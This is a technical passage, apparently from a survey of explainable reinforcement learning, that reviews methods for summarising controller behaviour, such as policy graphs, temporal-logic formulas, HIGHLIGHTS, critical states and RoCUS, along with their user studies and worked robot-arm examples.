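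Images are a more basic problem, because a reader learns almost nothing about behaviour from a test on the brightness of one pixel, even in a tree with three leaves. Some of the programs in Saulières's survey first identify the objects in an image and then build the tree from their positions, so the tree depends on the objects being identified correctly. Bewley and Lawry assume that each state variable is a number with a clear meaning, such as a speed.

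When actions are continuous, a leaf usually gives the average action over its states. If an arm swings left in half of a leaf's states and right in the other half, the average is no movement, even though the arm moves in all of those states. Reporting the spread of actions in each leaf would reveal the problem, and splitting the leaf further might solve it.

Exact methods also need the full table, which is impractical for controllers with billions of states. The largest controller in these tests had 16.6 million states. A neural network that takes continuous measurements has no finite table unless someone rounds its inputs, and a tree built from that table is exact only for the rounded states.

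### Whether people understand small trees

Researchers often treat a small tree as understandable by definition. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (2019) asserts that a reasonably sized tree with labelled variables lets a person understand a controller without watching it run. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) gives the usual argument that a person can consider a small enough tree all at once. Neither argument establishes how small the tree must be. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that the extent of the benefit is unclear without experiments on people.

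The few existing experiments are encouraging but limited. In the 2019 work on differentiable trees, 15 people worked out a controller's action in five states, using a tree, a list of rules or a simplified neural network. They were faster with the tree and the list, and rated both as easier to interpret and use. But a neural network whose output must be calculated by hand is a very weak baseline, and the experiment did not vary the size of the tree. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) found, in what it describes as a minimal study, that people who used logical rules drawn from robot controllers answered questions more accurately than chance.

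In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (2021), Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues compared trees, text and programs as explanations of trained controllers. They measured how well people could use each kind of explanation and what those people thought of it. They concluded that both trees and text are needed, and that systems should adapt their explanations to the user.

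Because studies with people are expensive, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes measuring how much time and memory a computer needs to run a controller instead. This could help researchers discard hopeless candidates. But a merged diagram may be harder for a person to follow than the tree it came from, even though it takes less memory.

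Following a tree on paper is also easier than predicting what the arm will do while working beside it at a conveyor belt. When the arm starts to move, a co-worker has no time to trace a route through the tests and has to remember the relevant leaf. The cautious arm's tree has four leaves, which might be few enough to remember. To test this, researchers would have to take the tree away before asking people what the arm will do.

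## Graphs and temporal formulas that show how behaviour unfolds

The leaves of the cautious arm's tree show when the arm pushes and when it stops, but not how often people interrupt a push before it succeeds. The order of events can also be hard to work out from a list of rules. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) describes a simulated workshop where making item 1 uses up items 3 and 4, and making item 3 uses up item 4. The quickest way to make item 1 is therefore to make item 4, then item 3, then another item 4, then item 1. The rule "make item 4 whenever there isn't one" is correct, but a reader has to follow the whole process to notice that the workshop makes item 4 twice.

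Topin and Veloso summarise a controller's behaviour as an abstract policy graph. Each node is a group of states in which the controller behaves similarly, and each arrow is labelled with the probability that the controller moves from one group to the next.

### How a program builds the graph

The program needs recorded transitions (a state, the action and the next state), a controller it can run, and the value of each state, meaning the total reward to expect from there on. It also needs states made of yes-or-no features, so somebody first has to convert measurements such as distances. It then works in five steps:

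1. It discards every transition in which the current controller would choose a different action. This lets it use records from training, when the controller was still changing. Iucci's warehouse record, which mixed earlier and later versions of the network, could have used such a filter.
2. It puts all transitions with the same action into one group.
3. It calculates how important each feature is within each group.
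4. It splits the group that has the most important feature into two, according to that feature, and repeats this until no feature's importance exceeds a threshold.
5. It sets the probability of going from one group to another to the share of the first group's transitions that end in the second.

The importance of a feature is

I = |q₁ − q₀| × √(p₀p₁),

where q₁ and q₀ are the average values of the states with and without the feature, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of such states in the group. Suppose the states in which the inspection arm pushes have an average value of 10 when nobody is within a metre and 4 when somebody is. If somebody is that close in 10% of them, the importance is 6 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 1.8, and a program with a threshold of 1 separates the two cases. If somebody is that close in only 1% of them, the importance is 0.6 and the program leaves them together. A rare situation can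 therefore disappear into a common one, even if it makes a large difference to the outcome. Lowering the threshold would bring it back, but would also add nodes that nobody needs.

### A graph with three nodes

Suppose a log contains 1,000 seconds in which the inspection arm was pushing a faulty part, and 750 seconds in which it had stopped in the middle of a push because someone was near. The belt waits until the part is in the bin. Counting where the arm was one second later gives a graph with three nodes:

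| Now | Pushing | Stopped | Part in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 0.5 (500 of 1,000) | 0.3 (300) | 0.2 (200) |
| Stopped | 0.4 (300 of 750) | 0.6 (450) | 0 |

When the arm leaves the "pushing" node, it goes to "stopped" with a probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%, and to "part in the bin" otherwise. So 40% of parts reach the bin without interruption, and 0.6², or 36%, are interrupted at least twice. The log covers 1,750 seconds and 200 parts, so the average part takes 8.75 seconds, including 3.75 seconds when the arm stands still.

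The most likely path goes straight from "pushing" to "part in the bin", with a probability of 0.2. Any detour is less likely because each extra step multiplies the probability by another number below 1. Someone who saw only the most likely path would not expect an interruption, although most parts have at least one.

The graph also assumes that the next node depends only on the present one, not on how the arm got there. The same log could come from an arm that always needs three uninterrupted seconds, if people interrupted 200 of 500 attempts after one second and 100 after two, and the other 200 succeeded. Yet the graph gives each attempt a 20% chance of success within the first second. Separate nodes for the first, second and third seconds of a push would correct this. Averaging over different conditions can cause larger errors. If people walk past every two seconds at lunchtime and rarely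 at other times, the arm finishes no pushes at lunchtime, but the graph still implies an average of 8.75 seconds.

Topin and Veloso measured the effect of this assumption in workshops with 15 items, or 32,768 states. The graphs always predicted later actions correctly when each action had only one possible outcome. When chance determined which ingredients the workshop used up, predictions became gradually less accurate further ahead. The number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items, so the graphs stayed small even for workshops with about a billion states. But these workshops suit the method because many of their states are interchangeable. For the largest workshops, the program also received about 268 million transitions, which a robot making ten decisions a second would need ten months to record.

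### Other ways to group the states

The nodes in Topin and Veloso's graphs have numbers instead of names. Liu and colleagues' system, CAPS, labels its nodes with predicates that a user supplies. It records at most 500 steps and adds artificial points evenly across the state space. It then grows a tree that separates the recorded steps from the artificial points, so that steps in a dense cluster end up in the same leaf. Cutting the tree at a lower height gives fewer and larger groups. CAPS chooses the height that minimises the sum of three quantities: the error in the values that the graph implies, the mixture of actions within each group, and a penalty for the number of groups.

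Each label consists of the predicates that hold in more than a set share of the group's states. If two of these exclude each other, such as "moving left" and "moving right", the label joins them with "or". Hayes and Shah's exact method is stricter, so a single unusual state can rule out a predicate. For one group of states in the task of balancing a pole on a cart, their method produced no description, while CAPS produced a long but usable one. However, a CAPS label can be false for some of the states in its group. Because CAPS forms the groups before it labels them, two groups could also receive the same label.

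*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) groups states by how readily the controller gets from one to another. The method defines the distance from one state to another as −log p, where p is the probability of the most likely path between them, and puts close states in the same group. Within each group it then looks for strategic states, which lie on many of the likely paths out of the group and are far from one another.

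In a grid with four rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost perfectly and the strategic states were the doors. A person would probably also describe the route as going through one door and then the next. Grouping the same states by action scattered each group across several rooms. However, a group that covers a whole room includes several actions, so the graph shows where the robot is heading but not its next move. In games with too many states to list, the program covers only the states within six or eight moves of a chosen starting point.

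Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, criticise the use of values and actions to form groups. Users have no intuitive sense of a state's value, and it is circular to explain an action by a group that the program formed from actions. They instead group states in which the neural network relies on the same inputs. Each group has a weight g between 0 and 1 for each input. The program replaces an input s with

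b + g × (s − b),

where b is the input's value in the starting state. With g = 0 the network receives no information about how the input has changed since the start, and with g = 1 it receives the true value. The program looks for groups and weights that leave the network's action probabilities almost unchanged while keeping the weights as small as possible.

Bekkemoen and Langseth tried this on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. In one group of states, the car accelerates to the left and the network uses only the car's speed, not its position. To test the groups, they replaced the network with a list of one fixed action per group. In Flappy Bird, a game of steering a bird between pipes, the list scored 458 on average, close to the network's 480. Groups based on state values alone scored 2.1. This suggests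 that relying on values alone is risky, but it doesn't test Topin and Veloso's method or CAPS, which also use actions.

| Method | States belong together if | What it needs besides recorded runs |
|---|---|---|
| Topin and Veloso | The action is the same and the values are similar | State values and yes-or-no features |
| Liu and colleagues | The states, actions and values are similar | State values and predicates |
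| Luss and colleagues | The controller is likely to go from one to the other | Transition probabilities, or a simulator to estimate them |
| Bekkemoen and Langseth | The network relies on the same inputs | The network itself, with a few meaningful inputs |

The methods also differ in how much they leave to the user. Bekkemoen and Langseth chose the number of groups by inspecting the results of several runs, and Luss and colleagues chose theirs based on what people could understand. CAPS chooses this number automatically but needs someone to write the predicates.

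### What people learned from the graphs

Liu and colleagues tested CAPS with 163 online workers. Each worker saw a still image of the car in Mountain Car, and most also saw one of three graphs. Those with a graph first had to find the node that matched the image. The researchers then showed them the right node and asked which action the car would take next.

| Graph | People | Right node | Right action | Both right |
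|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Older method with pictures in the nodes | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The 70% and 16% in the last column differ from the 80% and 10% in the paper's abstract, but CAPS has a large advantage either way. People without a graph did far worse than random guessing among the car's three actions, probably because they expected the car to drive straight at the hill. Common sense therefore cannot explain the 87% that people reached with CAPS.

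Only one of the 39 people given Topin and Veloso's unlabelled graph found the right node. The study does not show whether that graph would have worked as well as CAPS if its nodes had been labelled. Participants could see the graph while they answered, so they did not have to remember it.

In a second study, about 50 students used CAPS graphs that also gave the expected number of steps to the goal and the probability of failure. They answered three questions about each graph and could then ask up to three "what if" questions. Of the 44 who completed the Mountain Car part, 98% correctly identified the action at a given node and 80% correctly identified the number of steps. Confidence in understanding the controller rose for 48% of them and fell for 18%. In a simpler grid world, confidence rose for 29% of 51 people and fell for 20%. Since everyone saw a graph, the study cannot show how much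 CAPS contributed to these results.

Luss and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a controller's goal. They trained two controllers for a small version of Pacman, one to eat all the food and the other to hunt the ghost. Participants with technical backgrounds saw ten explanations based on strategic states and ten based on decision-tree rules, which the researchers had turned into pictures. For each, they chose "eat", "hunt" or "unclear". The researchers removed five apparent duplicates from the 37 responses. In the remaining responses, people identified the goal significantly more often with strategic states (p = 0.01). They answered "unclear" for fewer than 5% of these explanations, compared with more than 25% of the others.

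This task was easier than predicting an action, because participants knew both possible goals in advance. A single clue, such as Pacman ignoring the pill that makes the ghost edible, could be enough to identify the goal. The result supports using strategic states to show a controller's goal, but someone who recognises the hunter may still not know which way it will turn at the next junction.

### Summaries for teams of robots

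With several robots, even a graph of grouped states can become unreadable. Boggess and colleagues' graph for a simulated rescue team of one drone and two ground vehicles had 63 nodes and 577 transitions. Their program therefore extracts the most likely path from start to finish and turns it into a chart, with a row for each robot and a column for each step at which the team completes a task. The rescue team's chart shows the drone and the second ground vehicle rescuing the victim, then the two ground vehicles removing an obstacle, and finally the drone putting out a fire.

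In a study with 116 people, Boggess and colleagues compared these charts with animations of the same kind of path. On average, participants answered 1.8 of two questions correctly with charts and 0.9 with animations. They rated the charts as significantly more complete, but the other six measures did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that people may simply have liked watching the robots move.

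Like the three-node graph's most likely path, such a chart can leave out interruptions that happen most of the time. It also shows only which robots did a task on one path. One of the study's questions was which robots were *required* to remove an obstacle. If the chart shows the first and second robots removing it, the third might still have been able to help instead.

The order of tasks is even less certain when each robot has its own controller and can observe only its surroundings. For such teams, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* uses Hasse diagrams, which have arrows only between tasks whose order is known. Suppose one arm scans a part and then helps lift a crate, while another clears the belt and then helps lift the same crate. The program goes through each robot's list of tasks, adding a node for each new task and an arrow from each task to the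 next. It then deletes arrows that the others already imply. The finished diagram has arrows from scanning and clearing to lifting, but none between scanning and clearing, because the lists do not show which came first.

These Hasse diagrams are far smaller than the older kind, in which each robot has its own graph, but the comparison is uneven. In a test with nine rescue robots and seven tasks, a Hasse diagram of one run had eight nodes, while the older graphs had 534 nodes and covered 100 runs. The program can pick out the most frequent Hasse diagram as representative, but that did not help here because the 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. Any one of them is closer to a narration of a single run than to a summary of behaviour.

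In a study, 20 participants each used both kinds of summary and answered six questions with each. The questions were about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. Participants got an average of 4.25 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the old, a significant difference. The new summaries showed the three most frequent plans, a table of who did what, and the ordering rules in words, so the diagrams may not account for all of the improvement. Although participants learned their scores before rating the summaries, they rated the new kind significantly higher on only one of seven measures, completeness.

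A related method uses the diagrams to answer questions in sentences, with "must" for conditions that are certain and "may" for those whose order is unclear. In a separate study, 21 people answered more questions correctly with these sentences than with ones that left out the uncertainty, and rated them higher on all seven measures. The distinction helps less when almost no conditions are certain. In a warehouse test with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

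### Always, eventually and until

Some descriptions of order are easier to express in a sentence than in a graph. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds words about time to ordinary logic. For example, one could say that the inspection arm *always* stands still while a person is near, does not push a part *until* it has scanned it, and *eventually* puts it in the bin. In symbols, this is

G(near → still) ∧ (¬push U scanned) ∧ F(in bin).

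G means a condition holds at every moment of a run, and F means it holds at some moment. "A U B" means B becomes true at some point and A holds at every moment before then. The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The formula is true or false of a whole run, not a single state. A one-minute rollout can disprove the "always" claim but not the "eventually" claim, because the arm might still put the part in the bin a minute later. Signal temporal logic (STL), a related language, can set time limits, such as "within 20 seconds".

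Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, search for the formula that best explains a trained controller. Their formulas have the form "eventually A, and always B", where A and B are combinations of predicates. In one example, from a game of capture the flag between a blue and a red player, the blue player eventually reaches the red flag while the red player is not at the blue flag, and always either keeps away from the red player or stays in its own territory. The four predicates in this game allow 640 such formulas.

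Simply choosing a formula that is true of many runs would favour vague ones. "Eventually, the arm waits, scans, pushes or stops" is true of every run and explains nothing. Yuasa and colleagues therefore train a new controller to satisfy each candidate formula, and compare its action probabilities with those of the original controller. In each sampled state, they measure the difference by

D = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a)), summed over all actions a,

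where p(a) is the new controller's probability of taking action a and q(a) is the original's. Suppose the original controller pushes with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1. A new controller with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a D of 0.04, while one with 0.2 and 0.8 has a D of 1.36, so the first formula is a much better match in this state. The program then averages D over the sampled states, giving more weight to those in which the original controller strongly prefers one action.

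The search starts from a random formula and tries every formula that differs from it by one change, such as negating a predicate or moving it from the "eventually" part to the "always" part. It adopts the best of these and repeats the process. If no single change helps, it tries some larger changes before it stops. With four predicates, each step has up to 14 single changes to try, and the program may train several controllers for each. Every formula must also include every predicate, even irrelevant ones.

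An "always" in the resulting formula does not guarantee that the original controller behaves that way in every run. The program searches for the formula whose trained controller acts most like the original, but it does not check whether the original satisfies that formula every time. If the original learned its task imperfectly, the best match may describe what the original would do if it had learned better. A careful engineer would treat "the blue player always keeps away from the red player" as a hypothesis about the controller's goal and run the controller to look for exceptions.

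### Whether people can use the formulas

Researchers often claim that temporal formulas are understandable because each symbol has a precise meaning. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made such claims. None of the papers had tested the claim on people other than their authors. Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems.

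Participants saw the starting positions in a grid-based game of capture the flag, along with an STL specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win and, if not, whether some would lose or no plan could meet it. The specification appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Each person judged 30 cases after a tutorial with practice questions and earned extra money for correct answers.

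The average accuracy was 45%. Half of the 60 specifications in the pool were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants answered "valid" more often than not, both for valid specifications and for those that allowed the blue team to lose, which Siu and colleagues call an affirmation bias. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Participants as a whole were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

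Neither the format nor the complexity of the specification made a significant difference. The English version should have helped if the symbols had been the main obstacle, so the difficulty was probably in working out everything that a specification permits. Siu and colleagues describe earlier research that supports this. People with some training in LTL made mistakes about "eventually" and "until", but tended to do well translating formulas into English.

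The task was harder than reading a behaviour summary, because participants had to consider every plan that the specification allowed. A co-worker who only wants to know whether the arm stops for people can read that directly from the sentence. But the same bias could affect anyone who uses a formula to judge whether a robot is safe. For example, "The arm always stands still while a person is within half a metre, and eventually puts the part in the bin" allows the arm to swing out at full speed the moment the person steps back, even though it may sound like a complete safety rule.

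## Choosing example situations to show people

People find it hard to work out everything that a temporal formula permits. A designer can instead show them a few situations, usually as short video clips, and let them generalise. Clips need no predicates, and they convey things that are difficult to put into words, such as how suddenly an arm swings out. But a short clip shows only a tiny share of a robot's states, and viewers have to guess what the robot does in the rest. The designer therefore has to choose clips that lead people to guess correctly.

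### HIGHLIGHTS

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, look for states in which the choice of action matters most. They define the importance of a state s as

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a), taken over all actions a,

which is the action value of the best action minus that of the worst. Suppose the inspection arm has these action values:

| Situation | Wait | Scan | Push | Stop | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
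| Nobody near, no part under the camera | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Person beside the arm, which is at rest | 8 | 8 | −91 | 9 | 100 |
| Person in the path of the arm, which is already swinging | −91 | −91 | −91 | 9 | 100 |

The program runs the controller in a simulator and calculates the importance of every state it visits. In the experiments, it ran 50 games of Pacman and kept five clips of 40 steps each. A clip starts before the important state, to give some context, and ends ten steps after it. Once the program has five clips, it replaces the one with the least important state whenever it finds a state more important than that.

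The most important states may all be alike, so Amir and Amir also wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Suppose a summary has room for two clips. It already shows a person in the path of the swinging arm, with an importance of 100, and a sound part that the arm could wrongly push into the bin, with an importance of 30. The program then finds a state with another person in the arm's path, standing slightly to one side, with an importance of 90. HIGHLIGHTS replaces the clip of the sound part, leaving two nearly identical clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new state only with the most similar one in the summary, the first person, and keeps both existing clips because 90 is less than 100. To do this, it needs a measure of how similar two states are.

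Amir and Amir tested the clips with three Pacman controllers, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty online participants watched clips of pairs of controllers and chose which one should play for them, with a bonus for each right answer. The odds of a right answer were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. Clips from the start were particularly misleading about the strongest controller, which seemed to take more risks early on, so some viewers thought it would soon lose.

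In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised the odds of telling the two weakest controllers apart about fourfold over HIGHLIGHTS. That pair was the hardest to distinguish, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made no significant difference for the other two pairs. Researchers have since often used the clips as a baseline, and Admoni and colleagues tested their written summaries against them.

Viewers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, people choosing between the two stronger controllers were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no surer of their answers. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary are unaware of what it leaves out.

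A high score means only that a mistake in that state would have serious consequences. Luss and colleagues calculated the scores for a small version of Pacman in which the goal was to get food, and the most important states had Pacman right next to the food. Few people would need to see what it does there, and someone who wants to know which way it turns in the middle of the maze would learn little from such clips. The score also depends on the worst action, even if no sensible controller would choose it. Amir and Amir acknowledge that this makes the score unsuitable when there are many actions, since there is nearly always a terrible one among them.

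Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, multiply the score by a measure of how close the state is to the goal, then average the result over a whole run. They tested this on runs from all stages of a simulated moon lander's training. The five runs with the highest original scores all lasted until the 1,000-step limit and earned an average reward of 117. The five with the highest new scores took 319 steps on average and earned 207. The new score is therefore better at finding good landings, but a summary made up only of good landings would hide the crashes. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that even the original score picks out runs that show a controller at its best, and adds other criteria for choosing clips so that viewers also learn about the controller's limitations.

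### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average instead of the worst. A state is critical if

max Q(s,a) − (1/n) Σ Q(s,a) > t,

where n is the number of actions and t is a threshold. For the arm at rest beside a person, the average action value is −16.5, so the difference is 9 + 16.5 = 25.5. For the swinging arm the average is −66 and the difference is 75. HIGHLIGHTS gives both states the same importance, but this score is much higher when only one action is safe than when only one is dangerous.

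Their other definition uses the probabilities with which the controller chooses its actions. A state is critical if their entropy, −Σ p(a) ln p(a), is below a threshold. Entropy is high when the controller chooses almost at random and low when one action is much more likely than the others. It is 1.39 for four equally likely actions, but 0.17 if the arm stops with a probability of 97% and takes each of the other three actions with a probability of 1%. This definition works for networks that receive extra reward during training for acting randomly, because they learn to strongly favour one action only where the choice matters. Huang and colleagues trained their networks this way, but still found action values more reliable.

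Showing people a robot's critical states is meant to let them compare those states with their own ideas of what is critical. For example, a self-driving car might treat stopping as critical at a red light, for a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and at an empty crosswalk. A passenger who sees the empty crosswalk example may decide not to ride in the car. Another might ride in it but watch out for pedestrians who cross elsewhere, because none of the examples showed one.

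It is hard to notice what the clips leave out. If a network has not learned to take people into account, its action values will be about the same whether or not someone is in the arm's path. The score will then be low in the situation a co-worker most needs to see, and the only clue will be that none of the clips shows a person.

Huang and colleagues first studied how 72 online participants reacted to such errors in the game of Pong. They made up sets of critical states, most of which contained one mistake. A wrong action sharply reduced trust, but a missing or superfluous critical state did not reduce it significantly. Almost half of the people who had seen only correct behaviour would still have taken control in a situation similar to one they had just seen the robot handle.

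A second study used two networks that steered a simulated car past slower traffic. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. Their crash rates were similar, at one per 700 and one per 640 time steps, but the second network failed in a few simple situations. The 60 participants either watched a minute of driving by each network or saw what each did in random states or in ten critical states. To choose the ten, the researchers recorded 10,000 steps, kept the most critical tenth, sorted these into ten groups of similar states and took the most critical state from each.

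Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse network than from the better one. However, they were also less inclined than the other groups to take control from either network. This may be too much trust in a network that fails in some simple situations. They rated their trust in the better network higher, but the difference was not significant.

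### What the scores need from the controller

Huang and colleagues point out that their method works with any controller that outputs action probabilities or action values. This requires more than black-box access. The hand-written inspection rules have no action values, and they always choose the same action in a given state, so the entropy is 0 everywhere and every state would count as critical.

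Even when a controller has action values, the choice of clips depends on its internals as well as its behaviour. If two networks always choose the same actions but have learned different action values, HIGHLIGHTS may show different clips of them, and viewers could think they behave differently. The values may also be wrong. Amir and Amir warn that a poorly trained controller may not recognise the states that people consider important, although people most need to see the faults of such controllers.

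### RoCUS

The method for choosing situations in *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) only requires running the controller, normally in a simulator, and doesn't use action values. The user supplies a probability for each task and a measure of behaviour. A task is a particular set-up, such as the positions of the obstacles and the target, and its probability reflects how often the robot will meet it in use. The measure of behaviour turns a whole run into one number, such as the path length, the average distance to the nearest obstacle, the speed near obstacles or the jerkiness (how abruptly the acceleration changes).

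They call a behaviour intentional if the designers made the controller optimise it, and emergent if it arises without being in the objective. For example, if a network is rewarded only for bringing a robot's hand close to a target, the final distance to the target is intentional. The smoothness of the movement is emergent, and the arm may move smoothly to some targets and jerkily to others. Emergent behaviours are the most likely to surprise people because the designers didn't specify them.

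RoCUS looks for tasks that are both likely and strong in the chosen behaviour. Let π(t) be the probability of task t, p(τ|t) the probability that the controller produces trajectory τ in that task, and b(τ,t) the behaviour measured. The user chooses a target value b\*. Hardly any run has exactly this value, so a program that accepted only exact matches would find almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues therefore relax the condition. They treat each measurement as if it contained random error with a standard deviation of σ, and sample tasks and trajectories in proportion to

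π(t) × p(τ|t) × exp(−(b(τ,t) − b\*)² / (2σ²)).

This is the posterior distribution given a noisy measurement equal to b\*. The last factor is 1 when the behaviour matches the target exactly and falls towards 0 as the behaviour gets further from it.

Suppose an engineer wants to see when the inspection arm passes close to people. The behaviour is the distance at which it passes, the target is 0 and σ is 5 centimetres. The controller always produces the same trajectory for a given task, so p(τ|t) is 1 for that trajectory.

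| Task | Probability | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person beside the bin | 0.3 | 10 cm | 0.3 × 0.135 = 0.041 |
| Person leaning over the belt | 0.1 | 2 cm | 0.1 × 0.923 = 0.092 |
| Person reaching under the arm | 0.001 | 0 cm | 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 |

RoCUS would show the person leaning over the belt about twice as often as the person beside the bin, although the first situation is only a third as common. It would rarely show someone reaching under the arm. Zhou and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a search for the most extreme cases finds freak events and misses what people will encounter. In their example, a car that will drive only in New York City is unlikely to meet a farm animal at 60 miles per hour. But a safety engineer would want to know about the person reaching under the arm, and would need a separate search for the worst case.

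The user chooses a share α, and the program sets σ so that this share of ordinary runs lies within √3 × σ of the target. A smaller α gives examples that are closer to the target but less varied. The result is the same whether the distances are in centimetres or metres.

Searching for a particular value is called the matching mode. For behaviours with no natural upper limit, such as jerkiness, there is a maximal mode. The program first expresses each run's behaviour as b₀, the number of standard deviations above the average. It then converts this to

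β = 1 / (1 + e^(−b₀))

and uses 1 as the target for β. An average run has a β of 0.5, while runs two and four standard deviations above average have 0.88 and 0.98. The last two are so close that the probability of the task largely decides between them. To find the lowest values of a behaviour instead, the user reverses its sign.

The program can't calculate the weight of every task in advance, so it explores them with a method called Metropolis-Hastings sampling:

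1. It starts with a random task and runs the controller.
2. It changes the task slightly, for example by moving an obstacle, and runs the controller again.
3. If the new task has a higher weight, the program moves to it. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one.
4. It records the task it is now at and returns to step 2.

Zhou and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times for each analysis and discarded the first half of the samples, because early samples still depend on the starting point. Each analysis usually took one to three hours on an ordinary computer with a graphics card.

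### What RoCUS found

Zhou and colleagues first tested a simulated robot that crosses an arena with random obstacles, from the lower left corner to the upper right. They compared three controllers: a planner that builds a path by trying random points, a neural network trained to imitate smoothed versions of the planner's paths, and a formula that steers the robot toward the target and bends its path around obstacles. They used RoCUS to find tasks in which the robot stays close to a straight line.

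For the planner, most samples had a clear diagonal corridor with obstacles on both sides, as expected. The network mainly passed obstacles on the left. Nothing in its design favours one side, so the preference must have come from the training data or from chance during training. The network also kept very close to obstacles, because the smoothing had pulled the example paths tightly around them. On a real robot with slightly imprecise movements, this could cause collisions. For the formula, the samples often had obstacles near both ends of the corridor. This controller keeps steering around an obstacle after passing it, and obstacles in those positions happened to pull it back towards the straight line.

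The second test was a simulated arm with seven joints, mounted beside a table, which reached for points on either side of a T-shaped divider. When the researchers simulated the hand alone, the formula moved it to its target every time, but with the whole arm it succeeded in fewer than 15% of cases. They used RoCUS to find the targets that the hand came closest to, all of which were on the left. On the right, the forearm or elbow was more likely to catch on the divider, because the arm's joints are not symmetrical. Zhou and colleagues therefore widened the safety margin around the divider's edges from 10 to 20 centimetres, which kept the whole arm farther away and greatly improved the success rate. When they ran RoCUS again, the targets it returned were on both sides.

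Counting successes on the left and right would have revealed the same fault, but only if somebody had thought to compare the two sides. With RoCUS, the engineers only had to ask for the best runs and look at where they were. They still had to interpret the samples themselves, and they did not test whether other people would notice the same patterns. Because the program selects samples for being unusual, they don't show how common a behaviour is, and an engineer cannot apply the 3/n bound to them.

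### Two robots in the same situation

Someone choosing between two robots needs to see where they differ, and separate summaries may not show this. *I Don't Think So* looks for states in which the two robots' controllers choose different actions. In its user studies, people identified the better controller more accurately with clips of these states than with HIGHLIGHTS.

This approach breaks down when actions are continuous. Two controllers hardly ever choose exactly the same speed, so nearly every state would count as a disagreement. Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, measure how far apart the two robots are instead. They run both controllers in identical copies of a simulator while a search program decides what happens around them, such as where other people walk. At each step, the program earns

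Σ (a₁ − a₂)²,

where a₁ and a₂ are the two robots' actions and the sum is over the components of an action, such as forward and sideways speed. When one of the robots reaches the end of its run, the program earns a similar sum for the difference between their final states. This second part matters because two robots that keep swerving in opposite directions can have very different actions at every step and still end up side by side. The program tries many sequences of events and keeps those that earn the most.

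Du and colleagues tested this with a robot that has to cross a crowd of ten people without touching anyone. They took three versions of its network from different stages of training and showed 40 participants clips of two versions at a time. With the contrasting clips, people identified the better version in 114 of 120 cases (95%), compared with 65 of 120 (54%) with clips of random situations. When asked to rank all three versions, 65% got the order right with contrasting clips and 30% with random ones. Guessing would give about 50% for pairs and 17% for the ranking.

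The clips in this test agreed with the robots' overall performance, but the search does not guarantee this. The program looks for a large difference between the robots, regardless of which one does better. If the robot that is better overall fails badly in one unusual crowd, that clip could score highest, and viewers would choose the wrong robot. Showing each robot's success rate beside the clips would reduce this risk.

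### Starting from unfamiliar states

Clips from ordinary runs show only situations that the controller normally reaches. To show how it behaves in others, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, interrupt the controller at a random moment and let a second controller move the robot for a fixed number of steps. The original controller then takes over again, and the clip shows what it does from there. They use a second controller, rather than the easier method of placing the robot in a random state, because some random states might be impossible to reach in practice.

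The test used a grid with four rooms. The controller nearly always reached its goal from the room it had trained in, but usually failed when it started in another. Participants watched ten clips and then saw the controller start in that other room. They had to pick which of three videos showed what it did next. People who had seen the new kind of clip were right 36% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had seen critical states and 4% for those who had seen random clips. Each group had only ten people.

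Random guessing would give 33%, so the new clips did little more than stop people from wrongly expecting success. The other groups probably did expect it, because they had seen only successful runs. Frost and colleagues noticed that some participants assumed that if a controller does well in one situation, it does well everywhere. In a second task, people predicted whether the controller would succeed from a given state. The groups were right 63% to 69% of the time, with no significant difference between them.

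### Judging an update

People also tend to assume that an update is an improvement. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this with 280 people who corrected the moves of a controller in a grid world, where it had to collect coloured balls and avoid lava. After each of five rounds, a program replaced the controller with whichever of several ready-made ones agreed best with the corrections. The replacement was sometimes worse, and the researchers told participants that this could happen.

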